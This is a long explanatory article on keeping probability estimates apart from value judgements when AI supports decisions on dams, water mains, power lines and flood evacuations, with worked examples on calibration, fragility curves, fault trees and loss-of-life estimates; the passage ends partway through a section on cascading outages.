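# Separating risk estimates from value judgements in AI decision support for critical infrastructure

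## What a risk estimate says and what it leaves open

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and flood defence, whose failure endangers lives or the functioning of society. Operators often have to act before they know whether anything will fail. Many now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to estimate how likely a failure is and what damage it would do. Some of that software also recommends a response, which depends on how much people mind each possible result as well as how likely it is.

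In a hypothetical case, a week of heavy rain has left water seeping through an earth dam above a valley where 12,000 people live. The county's emergency manager can order an evacuation tonight or wait two days for a full inspection. A model gives a 2% probability that the dam fails before the inspection. A failure would kill about 300 people if the residents are at home and about 10 if they have left. An evacuation would cost $15 million and would probably kill one person, most likely a frail patient being moved from a nursing home.

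These are all claims of fact. Any of them could be wrong, and better instruments or more data could correct them. Together they imply an average of 6 deaths if everyone stays (2% of 300) and 1.2 if everyone leaves (2% of 10, plus the patient).

The manager still has to decide whether saving 4.8 lives on average justifies spending $15 million that the county could use elsewhere. She also has to decide how much it matters that residents may ignore the next order if she evacuates the valley and the dam holds, and whether it is acceptable to endanger nursing-home patients to protect their neighbours. Evidence alone does not settle these questions. They require value judgements, which are judgements about how much an outcome matters or how much risk is acceptable.

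### The three questions

Engineers take their standard account of risk from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which begins by distinguishing risk from hazard and uncertainty, terms that people tend to confuse. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source does actual harm. The ocean is a hazard, and someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a far greater risk than a passenger on a liner. Risk also differs from uncertainty because it involves a possible loss. An heir who does not yet know whether she will receive $1 million or $2 million is uncertain, but she faces no loss and so no risk.

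A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions:

- What can go wrong?
- How likely is it?
- If it happens, what are the consequences?

Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would cause. The risk is the whole set of triplets. For the dam, the scenarios might include seepage that hollows out the embankment, a flood that pours over the top, and a spillway gate that jams.

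Many engineers define risk more simply as probability multiplied by consequences, a definition that TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives alongside the triplets. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent mishap. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths has the same average death toll as one certain death. Whether the two are equally bad is a value judgement, and an analyst who reports only the average has made that judgement for the manager. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to report a curve instead, showing the probability that the loss exceeds each level of damage.

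They also allowed different kinds of damage, such as loss of life and loss of property, to stay separate. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, whose consequences are $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment, each left in its own units. A consequence profile is a list of this kind for one option, with its expected effects not yet added together.

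Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which is how often something happens in repeated trials, from probability, which measures what somebody knows. A 2% chance that a dam will fail this week is a probability in this sense, because the dam will go through this particular week only once. Kaplan and Garrick connected the two ideas with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives the dam a 2% probability of failure is exactly as confident that it will fail as that a blindfolded person will draw one of the coupons numbered 1 to 20.

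Kaplan denied that this makes probability a matter of taste, like the values. He borrowed the physicist E. T. Jaynes's argument that two reasoners with the same background information must arrive at the same probability. On this view, a probability depends on what the estimator knows and not on what the estimator wants, which is the main reason for thinking that an estimator can work without knowing the manager's priorities. But the argument describes an ideal reasoner. Human experts can read the same inspection file and disagree, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, warns that some may try to steer the information towards their own preferences.

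An estimate should also include a measure of its uncertainty. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, explains the two usual kinds with a die. If the die is fair, we know the chance of a six but not the result of the next throw, which is called aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the chance itself is in doubt, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A 2% estimate for a well-instrumented dam can therefore rest on much better knowledge than a 2% estimate for a dam whose drawings are missing, and a manager with time to order more tests would want to know which kind of estimate she has.

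A risk estimate can also leave out scenarios that nobody thought of. Critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety argued that its results deserved no trust because every list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are incomplete, but proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also pointed out that the objection applies equally to the alternatives. Leaving the valley, for example, has unlisted scenarios too.

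*Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) argues that the three questions are too narrow. It accepts probability as a disciplined way to represent uncertainty but holds that probabilities are "formally silent on questions of salience, valuation, and tolerability". It also argues that values enter every analysis earlier, when someone chooses which harms to count.

### Expected utility

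Decision theory has a standard formula for joining the estimates to the values. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the manager takes action a. U(o) is its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is in the eyes of the person deciding. The formula tells her to choose the action with the highest total. P is the estimator's part and U is hers.

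A utility reflects a person's preferences, unlike a water level, which can be measured in the world. One way to obtain it is to ask the person about gambles. An analyst can give the best outcome (everyone stays, the dam holds) a utility of 0 and the worst (everyone stays, the dam fails) a utility of −100, then ask the manager to compare a needless evacuation with a gamble between the worst outcome and the best. If she finds the two equally bad when the chance of the worst outcome is 1%, a needless evacuation has a utility of −1 for her. A colleague who worries more about false alarms and nursing-home patients might say 3%, which gives −3. The table gives the remaining values.

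| Outcome | Probability, given the action | Manager's utility | Colleague's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, dam holds | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, dam fails | 2% | −100 | −100 |
| Leave, dam holds | 98% | −1 | −3 |
| Leave, dam fails | 2% | −10 | −12 |

Staying has an expected utility of −2 for both the manager and her colleague. Leaving has an expected utility of −1.18 for the manager, who should order the evacuation, and −3.18 for her colleague, who should wait. They agree about every fact in the case and differ only in their values. The decision depends just as much on the evidence. If the engineers halve their estimate of the probability of failure to 1%, the manager's expected utility is −1 for staying and −1.09 for leaving, so she should also wait, although her values have not changed. Her action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than waiting, is between 1% and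 2%.

The utilities also reflect a person's risk attitude, which is how much more or less they mind a rare large loss than frequent small losses with the same average. In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) describes a risk-averse person as fearing an extra $100 million of loss more on top of a $900 million loss than on its own. For outcomes in a single unit such as dollars, she measures the attitude as −U″(x)/U′(x), the rate at which the slope of the utility curve falls, relative to the slope itself. If x is the money a person has left, a positive value means risk aversion. She insists that no risk attitude is right or wrong. The axioms behind expected utility, which go back to the mathematician John von Neumann, require consistency (nobody may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A) but leave the utilities to the person deciding.

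### The 1983 report

The best-known official statement of the division is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study requested by Congress after a decade of disputes over regulating chemicals. During the 1970s US agencies had to decide what to do about substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, often on thin evidence, and some critics feared that policy was distorting the science. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's history of the subject, an earlier document on pesticides had already recommended analysing health data independently of economic impact.

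*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the National Academies' chapter on terminology, defines risk assessment as the use of facts to work out the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It defines risk management as weighing policy options and choosing among them, considering the risk assessment alongside engineering, social, economic and political concerns. The chapter adds that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about acceptable risk and reasonable cost.

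The committee's main recommendation was that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities. It also asked agencies to put assessments in writing and have independent scientists review the major ones. It wanted uniform guidelines for drawing inferences from incomplete data, and a permanent board to review the methods. D. Warner North, who sat on the committee, wrote in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that most of the recommendations concerned how to summarise the science for decision-makers.

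Congress had asked whether risk assessment should move from the regulatory agencies to separate organisations. The National Research Council committee concluded that this was "not appropriate", so its report does not support separating scientists from officials in this way. The committee reasoned that a move would add nothing to the knowledge base, make assessors slower to respond to the agencies' needs, and disrupt the two-way communication it thought desirable. It had also compared agencies with different structures and found no clear advantage in any of them, though it acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult.

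The National Research Council committee's line also did not cleanly separate facts from values. Several mathematical curves may fit the results of an animal experiment equally well yet predict very different risks at the low doses people actually encounter. The committee accepted that choosing a curve may involve policy as well as science. It called such choices "risk assessment policy" and left them on the assessment side, provided that assessors stated them openly. A dam engineer faces a similar choice when estimating a flood larger than any on record. This comparison goes beyond the report, in which the committee wrote mainly about cancer from chemicals and claimed some relevance to environmental health in general, but not to the safety of structures.

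### Predictions, choices and prose

Three kinds of AI system can take part in a decision like the one about the dam. The first, a predictive model, estimates P and does not require U. It might calculate the 2%, or the number of deaths, from sensor readings and past failures.

An optimiser returns an action, such as "open gate 3" or "evacuate". To rank the actions, it must contain U or an equivalent, which its designers may call a cost function or a penalty. Turning a predictive model into an optimiser can take few changes. Paté-Cornell describes influence diagrams, which are charts of uncertain events joined by arrows representing conditional probabilities. A diagram with only events and outcomes yields a risk estimate, and it yields a recommended choice once an analyst adds a decision and the utilities.

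A language model can combine a risk estimate and a value judgement in one sentence. Asked about the dam, it might reply that the risk is low and that an evacuation would be premature. "Low" could mean 2% or 0.1%, and whether an evacuation is premature depends on how a false alarm is weighed against 300 deaths. The manager sees neither the probability nor the weighting. Paté-Cornell argues that qualitative risk analysis by human experts often mixes facts with preferences, and the same concern applies to machine-written text.

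Any of these systems can serve as decision support, meaning that it informs or advises a person or body that remains responsible for the decision (the accountable decision-maker). An optimiser that opens spillway gates without human approval is not decision support.

Paté-Cornell applies the division to AI systems, which she says gather and process information and sometimes also suggest decisions or carry them out. With respect to preferences, she writes, "information should be neutral; decisions are not". Neutral information is a standard to aim for, and she grants that biased training data or biased processing can prevent a system from meeting it. Her claim about decisions is that any system that recommends under uncertainty reflects some risk attitude, whether or not anyone chose it. Errors of fact can generally be checked, but a risk attitude has no correct value to check against. Designers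 can at most match it to the person who decides, and to do so they must be able to find the attitude inside the system and change it.

Paté-Cornell gives the example of a patient whose needle biopsy was negative but whose image remained slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient judged herself less risk-averse than the system, took a second medical opinion and declined. Twenty-five years later she was free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell considers her decision right. The outcome is weak evidence for that, since a reckless choice can also turn out well. The patient also knew things about her health and family history that the system did not, so part of the disagreement was about P rather than U. The case does show why she needed to see P and U separately, because she could not have told from the recommendation alone which of them she was rejecting.

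Unlike a patient deciding for herself, the manager above the valley is choosing for 12,000 people. Software that reproduced the manager's risk attitude perfectly could still be wrong for many of them. Paté-Cornell notes that the analyst may not know who the decision-maker will be, or that a system may advise a group whose members have different utilities. This is the usual situation with infrastructure.

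## Estimating the probability that infrastructure fails

Engineers estimate a figure like the 2% for the dam in different ways, depending mainly on how often that kind of infrastructure fails. Water mains burst often enough that engineers can fit a model to past bursts. Power lines mostly fail in bad weather, so the chance that one fails this week depends on the forecast. A well-built dam may never have come close to failing, so the engineer has to break its failure down into smaller events for which records exist.

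### Learning from past failures

The water utility in Ljubljana, Slovenia, recorded 2,281 failures on its 1,190 kilometres of mains between 2010 and 2024 (Kozelj and Abert Fernández, 2025, *Predicting Water Distribution Pipe Failures Using Machine Learning and Cross-Infrastructure Data*). With that many examples, a model can learn which pipes tend to break.

One option is a survival model, which estimates how long a pipe lasts. Its basic output is S(t), the probability that a pipe is still intact at age t. Suppose 80% of cast-iron pipes reach age 60 without a break and 78.4% reach age 61. An unbroken 60-year-old pipe then has a 2% chance of breaking in the next year, because 1 − 0.784/0.80 = 0.02.

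Most pipes in any register have not broken yet. Averaging only the lifetimes of the broken ones would underestimate how long pipes last, since the long-lived ones are still in the ground. Statisticians call the intact pipes right-censored, meaning that their lifetimes are known only to exceed their present age. A survival model can use these pipes too. When the model is fitted, a pipe that broke at age 50 contributes the probability of breaking at that age, while one still intact at 50 contributes S(50), the probability of surviving beyond it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) lists this use of censored data among the main reasons for using survival models in maintenance. The review *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* describes a Danish district-heating network with about 20 years of records, where many pipes had not failed and some installation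 dates were missing. The researchers had to modify their fitting formulas to use the incomplete records.

A classification model estimates only whether a pipe will break within a fixed period. *Improving Urban Water Security through Pipe-Break Prediction Models* suggests machine learning for utilities concerned about near-term breaks. For long-term planning, it suggests survival models because these models can use censored records.

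*Integrating machine learning and multi-criteria decision analysis for health risk management* (Sangroula, Viñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification model trained to identify which pipes in a water network in Skåne, southern Sweden, had broken at least once in the past 20 years. The inputs were each pipe's length, diameter, age, material, elevation, soil and water pressure, any nearby roads or railways, and a score for how strongly failures elsewhere would disturb it. Only about 7% of the pipes had broken, which gives a model few examples of failure to learn from, so the researchers repeated randomly chosen broken pipes in the training data to balance the two groups. They tried three kinds of model and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the records.

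The test used a held-out 13.5-kilometre part of the network with 455 pipes, 35 of which had broken. The forest flagged 39 pipes, of which 21 had broken, and missed the other 14 broken pipes. Its accuracy was 93%, only slightly better than the 92% from predicting that no pipe ever breaks.

A more informative measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen broken pipe gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The forest reached 0.897, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.95. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached 0.858, so this small test gives only a weak reason to prefer the forest.

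The test pipes came from a different part of the network but from the same 20 years, so the result shows that the model generalises to new streets, not that it can predict future breaks. Each probability also covers the full 20 years. A pipe with a 40% chance of at least one break in that time has only about a 2.5% chance in a single year, if the risk is constant. Sangroula and colleagues caution that their probabilities "do not represent absolute failure predictions", and their map shows only which pipes are more vulnerable than others.

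### Ranking and calibration

A ranking is enough for deciding which pipes to inspect first, but the emergency manager above the valley, whose action threshold lay between 1% and 2%, needs calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated when, for example, events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time.

A hypothetical utility has 100 old mains and 1,000 newer ones. In one year, 8 old mains and 2 newer ones burst. Model A had given every old main a probability of 8% and every newer main 0.2%, which matches what happened. Model B had given them 80% and 2%. Both models ranked the old mains as riskier, so they have the same ROC AUC, about 0.86. But Model B predicted 100 bursts, and there were 10. A utility that replaced every main with a risk above 1% would replace 100 mains using Model A's estimates and all 1,100 using Model B's.

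The Brier score exposes the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability they do not believe. Model A scores 0.0085 and Model B scores 0.056. Giving every main the average rate, 10 in 1,100, would score 0.0090, so Model B does worse than this baseline even though it ranks the mains well. Brier scores for rare events all look small, so analysts often report a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a reference forecast. Model A's skill score relative to the average rate is about 6%.

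A model of pipe failures in Ljubljana probably made an error similar to Model B's. Failures were rare among the 52,605 pipe sections, so Kozelj and Abert Fernández made each failed section count 50 times as much as an intact one during training. Accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer leaks was already a value judgement. The model ranked the sections well, with a ROC AUC of 0.91. They also reported log loss, another score for probabilities, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. They took the result, 0.25, as a sign of good calibration.

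A simple check suggests, however, that the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. The paper's figures for accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 2.4% of the sections had failed. Predicting 2.4% for every section would give a log loss of about 0.11, less than half the model's. Even if each of the 2,281 failures had occurred in a different section, predicting the average failure rate for every section would give 0.18, still lower than the model's. The weighting is probably the cause. In a model that fits its weighted data well, counting each failure 50 times turns a true probability of 2% into an output of about 50%. By the same arithmetic, a section with a score of 80%, which the paper classes as "high risk or virtual certainty", would have a true probability of about 7%. The weighting does not affect the ranking of sections, so the utility can still use the map to choose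 where to send its inspectors.

Analysts can often correct a model's calibration after training it. Sangroula and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the forest's raw scores into probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. The method needs enough failures to fit the curve and to check it, and 35 broken pipes allow only a rough check.

### Load and strength

Systems fail when the load on them exceeds their capacity, as Paté-Cornell puts it, and for many assets the load changes from day to day while the strength hardly does. A fragility curve gives the probability that an asset fails at each level of load. Engineers derive such curves from damage in past storms, from computer models, from expert judgement and from physical tests, such as shaking a model of a building on a table that imitates an earthquake. A common form is

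P(failure | load x) = Φ(ln(x/m) / β)

where m is the load at which half of such assets fail, β measures how much their strength varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To get the probability of failure this week, the engineer multiplies the chance of each load by the chance of failure at that load and adds up the results. The figures below are for an imaginary power line in the path of a storm.

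| Strongest gust | Forecast probability | Chance the line fails at that gust | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 km/h | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 100–130 km/h | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 130–160 km/h | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Over 160 km/h | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.0% |

Half of the risk comes from gusts that have a 3% chance of occurring. If the forecast put that chance at 1% and moved the other 2% to the lowest band, the total probability of failure would fall to 2%. An engineer who used only the most likely gust would report 0.1%, which is 30 times too low. The calculation needs a forecast that gives probabilities, and those probabilities must be accurate for extreme gusts.

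### Machine-learned weather forecasts

Those probabilities increasingly come from machine learning. A conventional weather model solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. A machine-learned model is trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one, and it produces a forecast in minutes. Forecasters run either kind many times with slight variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The share of runs with gusts over 160 km/h estimates the probability for the last band of the table.

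The clearest success is in forecasting hurricane tracks. The US National Hurricane Center began using a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2025. In a preliminary comparison of 13 storms that year, DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced the storm by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle (KJZZ, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The center still blends several models. One of its officials told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI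 sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*).

A power line's probability of failure depends on wind speed as well as the storm's path, and the evidence on how well AI models forecast wind speed is mixed. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence, three days ahead, that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before it hit Jamaica. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found improvements in several respects. But the intensities forecast by the operational models stayed close to those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather used in their training. The coarse resolution of such reconstructions tends to smooth out the strongest winds near a storm's centre, so a grid operator should not assume that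 a model that forecasts the track well also gives accurate gust probabilities.

Researchers disagree more sharply about heat, which can overload power lines and the cooling systems of power stations. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on weather that broke local records. Their data for 2020 contained 162,751 heat records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics model did better than the AI models, which underestimated the records. The AI models were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and Zhang explains in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that they behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

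Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models each gave a single forecast, and their training pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 42°C and a 90% chance of 34°C, the average is 34.8°C, which breaks no record even though there is a real danger of one. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 42°C.

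Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat from Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than that from the European centre's physics ensemble. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble's probabilities implied, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2. Depending on the forecast's lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A statistical correction of the kind many weather services apply improved the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 14%, closing part of the gap.

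The advantage shrinks when the measurements come from weather stations. WeatherNext 2's three-day improvement for records was then 10%, and about half of all station records were higher than all of its runs. The ranking against ERA5 was inconsistent. Wessel and colleagues' comparison is still the more relevant one for someone with a fragility curve, who needs probabilities rather than a single best guess. Their study covers one year and one variable, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond anything on record. An operator worried about heat now has good reason to use these ensembles. It would be prudent to run a physics-based ensemble alongside them for unprecedented wind or rain.

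### Building a rare failure from smaller events

When failures are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases and do not depend on a single load, engineers use event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a flood, and branches at each later point where something can work or fail. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Engineers often combine the two, using a fault tree to calculate the probability of one branch of an event tree.

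Nuclear engineers were among the first to use such methods in detail. Paté-Cornell writes that their analyses begin with an event such as a ruptured pipe, trace how the state of the plant changes afterward, and then estimate the release of radioactive material. Some parts in the first plants had no operating history, so the engineers borrowed data from the reactors on early US Navy submarines.

The same approach works for a dam. Suppose its spillway gates need electricity to open. A great flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, and during one the grid supply has a 20% chance of failing. There are two backup diesel generators, and each fails to start 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). But both generators are in the same basement, and the analyst estimates that a great flood has a 2% chance of filling it.

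| | Independent failures | Shared basement |
|---|---|---|
| Great flood in a given year | 1% | 1% |
| Grid supply fails | 20% | 20% |
| Both generators fail | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Gates have no power, per year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 22,000 |

The shared cause makes the failure nine times as likely. It also changes which improvement is worth paying for. If the failures were independent, adding a third generator in the basement would reduce the risk to 1 in 4 million. When the tree includes basement flooding, the risk only falls to about 1 in 25,000, because a flood would disable all three generators. Moving one generator upstairs would reduce the risk far more.

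An analyst who overlooks the danger of putting a dam's backup generators in the same basement will get a badly wrong estimate. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilistic assessments with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. For example, a rule that backup generators must stand in separate rooms would protect the dam even if nobody had thought of that danger.

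### Checking very small probabilities

A water utility can check low probability estimates by pooling them across many mains and counting the bursts. If it gives each of 10,000 mains a 0.1% chance of bursting, about 10 should burst. Nobody can check the estimate this way for a failure expected once in 22,000 years.

Suppose an asset fails with probability p in any year. The chance of seeing no failure in n asset-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches 3. After n asset-years without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the annual rate is below about 3/n. A hundred similar dams observed for 30 years give 3,000 dam-years. If none fails, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, and an analyst cannot confirm a lower rate from that record. Confirming a rate below 1 in 22,000 would take about 66,000 dam-years without a failure.

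Such a record also does little to distinguish a good tree from a bad one. The chance of 3,000 years without a failure would be 98.5% if the true rate were 1 in 200,000 a year, and 87% if it were 1 in 22,000.

Engineers can still test the branches. By the same formula, sixty generator starts without a failure put the failure rate below 5%. Near misses are useful too. Paté-Cornell counts them as evidence of how much load a system can take, and cites the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew had seen several near misses and hoped the well would hold on their watch.

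### When the records mislead

A model can be well calibrated on its test data and still fail when conditions change. A random forest predicts from the examples in its training data, so it gives a 120-year-old pipe much the same probability as the oldest pipes in that data, even if pipes start to crumble at 110. New materials, heavier traffic or a drier climate can also take a network outside the conditions the model learned from. The problem may not be visible in the output, which is still a number between 0 and 1. One test, which Wessel and colleagues recommend for weather models, is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it can still forecast them. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists possible remedies, including adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining learned and physical models.

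Past repairs also distort the records, because the failures they prevent never appear in them. Suppose a utility has 1,000 badly corroded mains, each with a 10% chance of bursting this year. Its crews replace 800 of them in January, and 20 of the remaining 200 burst. A database that lists 1,000 corroded mains and 20 bursts implies a rate of 2%, and a model trained on it will underestimate the risk from corrosion. If the utility relies on that figure and stops replacing badly corroded mains, it can expect 100 bursts a year from the next 1,000.

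The analyst can treat the replaced mains as censored in January, which leaves 20 bursts among 200 mains and brings the estimate back to 10%. But this works only if the crews chose which corroded mains to replace more or less at random. If they chose the worst ones, the 200 left in the ground were sturdier than average, and even 10% is too low.

Selection of this sort may explain an odd finding in Laven's thesis, *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction*. In more than 10 million pipe-years of records from four countries, the break rate peaked at an age of about 40 years and then declined for several decades. The rate may have declined because utilities had already replaced many of the weak pipes, in which case a 40-year-old main will not become safer as it ages.

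Acting on a model's estimates makes them harder to check. If crews repair the pipes the model ranks as most likely to burst, few of those pipes burst, and the model then looks too pessimistic when compared with the records. The utility could measure the error by leaving a random sample of high-risk pipes unrepaired, which may be tolerable for small mains but would be unacceptable for a dam. For fires started by power lines, Warner (2024), in *Adapting to Wildfire Risk in the California Electric Power Sector*, instead compared circuits that had received prevention work with similar circuits that had not.

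### What an estimate has to state

An estimate of the probability of failure has to specify both the event and the period; "the risk of failure is 2%" is too vague to act on. Failure may be defined as any leak in a pipe model, while a dam engineer may mean a breach that empties the reservoir. The period matters because a 2% risk by the weekend calls for a very different response from a 2% risk over 20 years.

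The manager also needs an interval showing how far the figure could move with better knowledge. An interval from 0.5% to 6% includes her action threshold, so another day of tests might change her decision. If the interval runs from 1.9% to 2.1%, more tests would probably be a waste of time. The engineer should also give the range of conditions in which the estimate is valid.

For the dam above the valley, a usable estimate might therefore be: "The probability that seepage breaches the embankment before noon on Thursday is 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 6%, provided the reservoir stays below 212 metres." If rain pushes the water above 212 metres before then, the 2% no longer applies and the manager needs a new estimate.

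## Estimating what a failure would do

The 2% estimate for the dam is the chance of a breach before Thursday's inspection. How many people a breach would kill depends partly on what the emergency manager does beforehand, because the same flood could reach the valley while 12,000 people are asleep there or after they have evacuated. She therefore needs an estimate of the consequences for each option, including doing nothing.

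### A profile for each option

The table gives a consequence profile for three options. Two are the manager's original choices. In the third, everyone stays at home and a crew watches the dam around the clock, which would give the valley an extra hour of warning.

| Expected effect | Stay | Stay, with a crew at the dam | Evacuate tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 6 (2% chance of 300) | 2.4 (2% chance of 120) | 1.2 (one patient, plus a 2% chance of 10) |
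| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $200,000 | $15 million |
| Damage to buildings | $8 million (2% chance of $400 million) | $8 million | $8 million |
| Nights away from home before the inspection | 0 | 0 | 24,000 |
| Willingness to obey the next order | No change | Probably no change | May fall if the dam holds |

The third option, posting a crew, weakens the case for evacuating. An evacuation saves an average of 4.8 lives compared with doing nothing, at about $3 million per life, but only 1.2 compared with posting a crew, at about $12 million per life.

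The damage to buildings is the same in every column because an evacuation doesn't protect them. A forecast that a breach would cause $400 million of damage could be accurate and still be useless for this choice. The forecast would matter if the manager were also considering lowering the reservoir, which would make a breach less likely.

Adding the rows together would require weighing a death against a night away from home, which is a value judgement. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a US method for comparing national threats, also treats health, economic, environmental and governance effects as separate attributes. Even a single row involves a choice of measure. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of US coal mining, where accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell while deaths per 1,000 employees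 rose. Both figures were correct, and they diverged because each miner was producing more coal, so whether mining appeared to be getting safer depended on which measure was used.

A profile also includes estimates of cause and effect, which a model that forecasts well can get wrong. Suppose officials ordered evacuations before 20 severe floods, which killed an average of five people each, and let residents stay during 80 mild floods, which killed an average of one each. A model trained on these records could learn that evacuations are associated with four extra deaths per flood. This association is useful for forecasting because officials order evacuations when floods are severe, but a manager who mistook it for the effect of evacuating would leave people in the water's path. To estimate the effect of an order, the analyst must compare floods of similar severity or simulate the same flood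 with and without the order. The simulation without the order should allow for residents who leave on their own after hearing about the seepage.

### Estimating loss of life

For a dam breach, engineers commonly divide the flooded area into zones and calculate for each one:

deaths = people at risk × share still present × fatality rate

A hydraulic model estimates the water's depth, speed and arrival time. The share of the population still in the area when the water arrives depends on how quickly people hear the warning, believe it and leave. The fatality rate is the proportion of those still there who die, and analysts base it largely on past floods. It rises with depth and speed, because deep, fast water destroys houses while shallow water leaves people time to go upstairs.

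The figure of 300 deaths for the valley could come from the following estimates, which assume that somebody notices the breach as it starts and sounds the alarm at once.

| Zone | People at risk | Water arrives after | Share still present | Depth and speed | Fatality rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper valley | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 80% | 4 m at 3 m/s | 30% | 240 |
| Middle valley | 3,000 | 1.5 hours | 30% | 2 m at 1.5 m/s | 5% | 45 |
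| Lower valley | 8,000 | 2.5 hours | 15% | 1 m at 0.5 m/s | 1.25% | 15 |
| Total | 12,000 | | | | | 300 |

With an extra hour of warning, the share of people still present falls to 30% in the upper valley, 15% in the middle and 10% in the lower. Deaths fall to about 90, 23 and 10, or roughly 120 in total. If the alarm came an hour late, the water would reach the upper valley before any warning, and total deaths would rise to 450.

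A second extra hour would save only about 50 more people. By then, most of those still in the valley have not heard the alarm, cannot leave without help or refuse to go. The calculation assumes that 10% remain however long they have. An evacuation tonight would leave fewer people behind because crews would have time to knock on doors and bring buses. If only 2% stay, a breach would kill 11 people, which is the "about 10" in the manager's original figures.

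Four-fifths of the estimated deaths are in the upper valley, so the total depends heavily on the fatality rate there. A rate of 15% would reduce the total to 180, and 60% would raise it to 540. The manager should see that range as well as the estimate of 300. The analyst should also check whether the causes of the breach would hinder evacuation. If the rain that weakens the dam also floods the only road out, far more than 80% of the upper valley's residents may still be at home when the water arrives.

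### How outages spread

Water pumps, phone masts and hospitals all need electricity, so a power cut can stop them once their backups run out. A simple model represents each service as a point and each dependency as an arrow between points. Every arrow has a time attached, which is how long the service can run without that supply. Service i then fails at time

Tᵢ = minⱼ (Tⱼ + Bᵢⱼ)

where Tⱼ is the time at which supply j fails and Bᵢⱼ is how long service i can manage without it. The minimum picks out whichever supply fails the service first.

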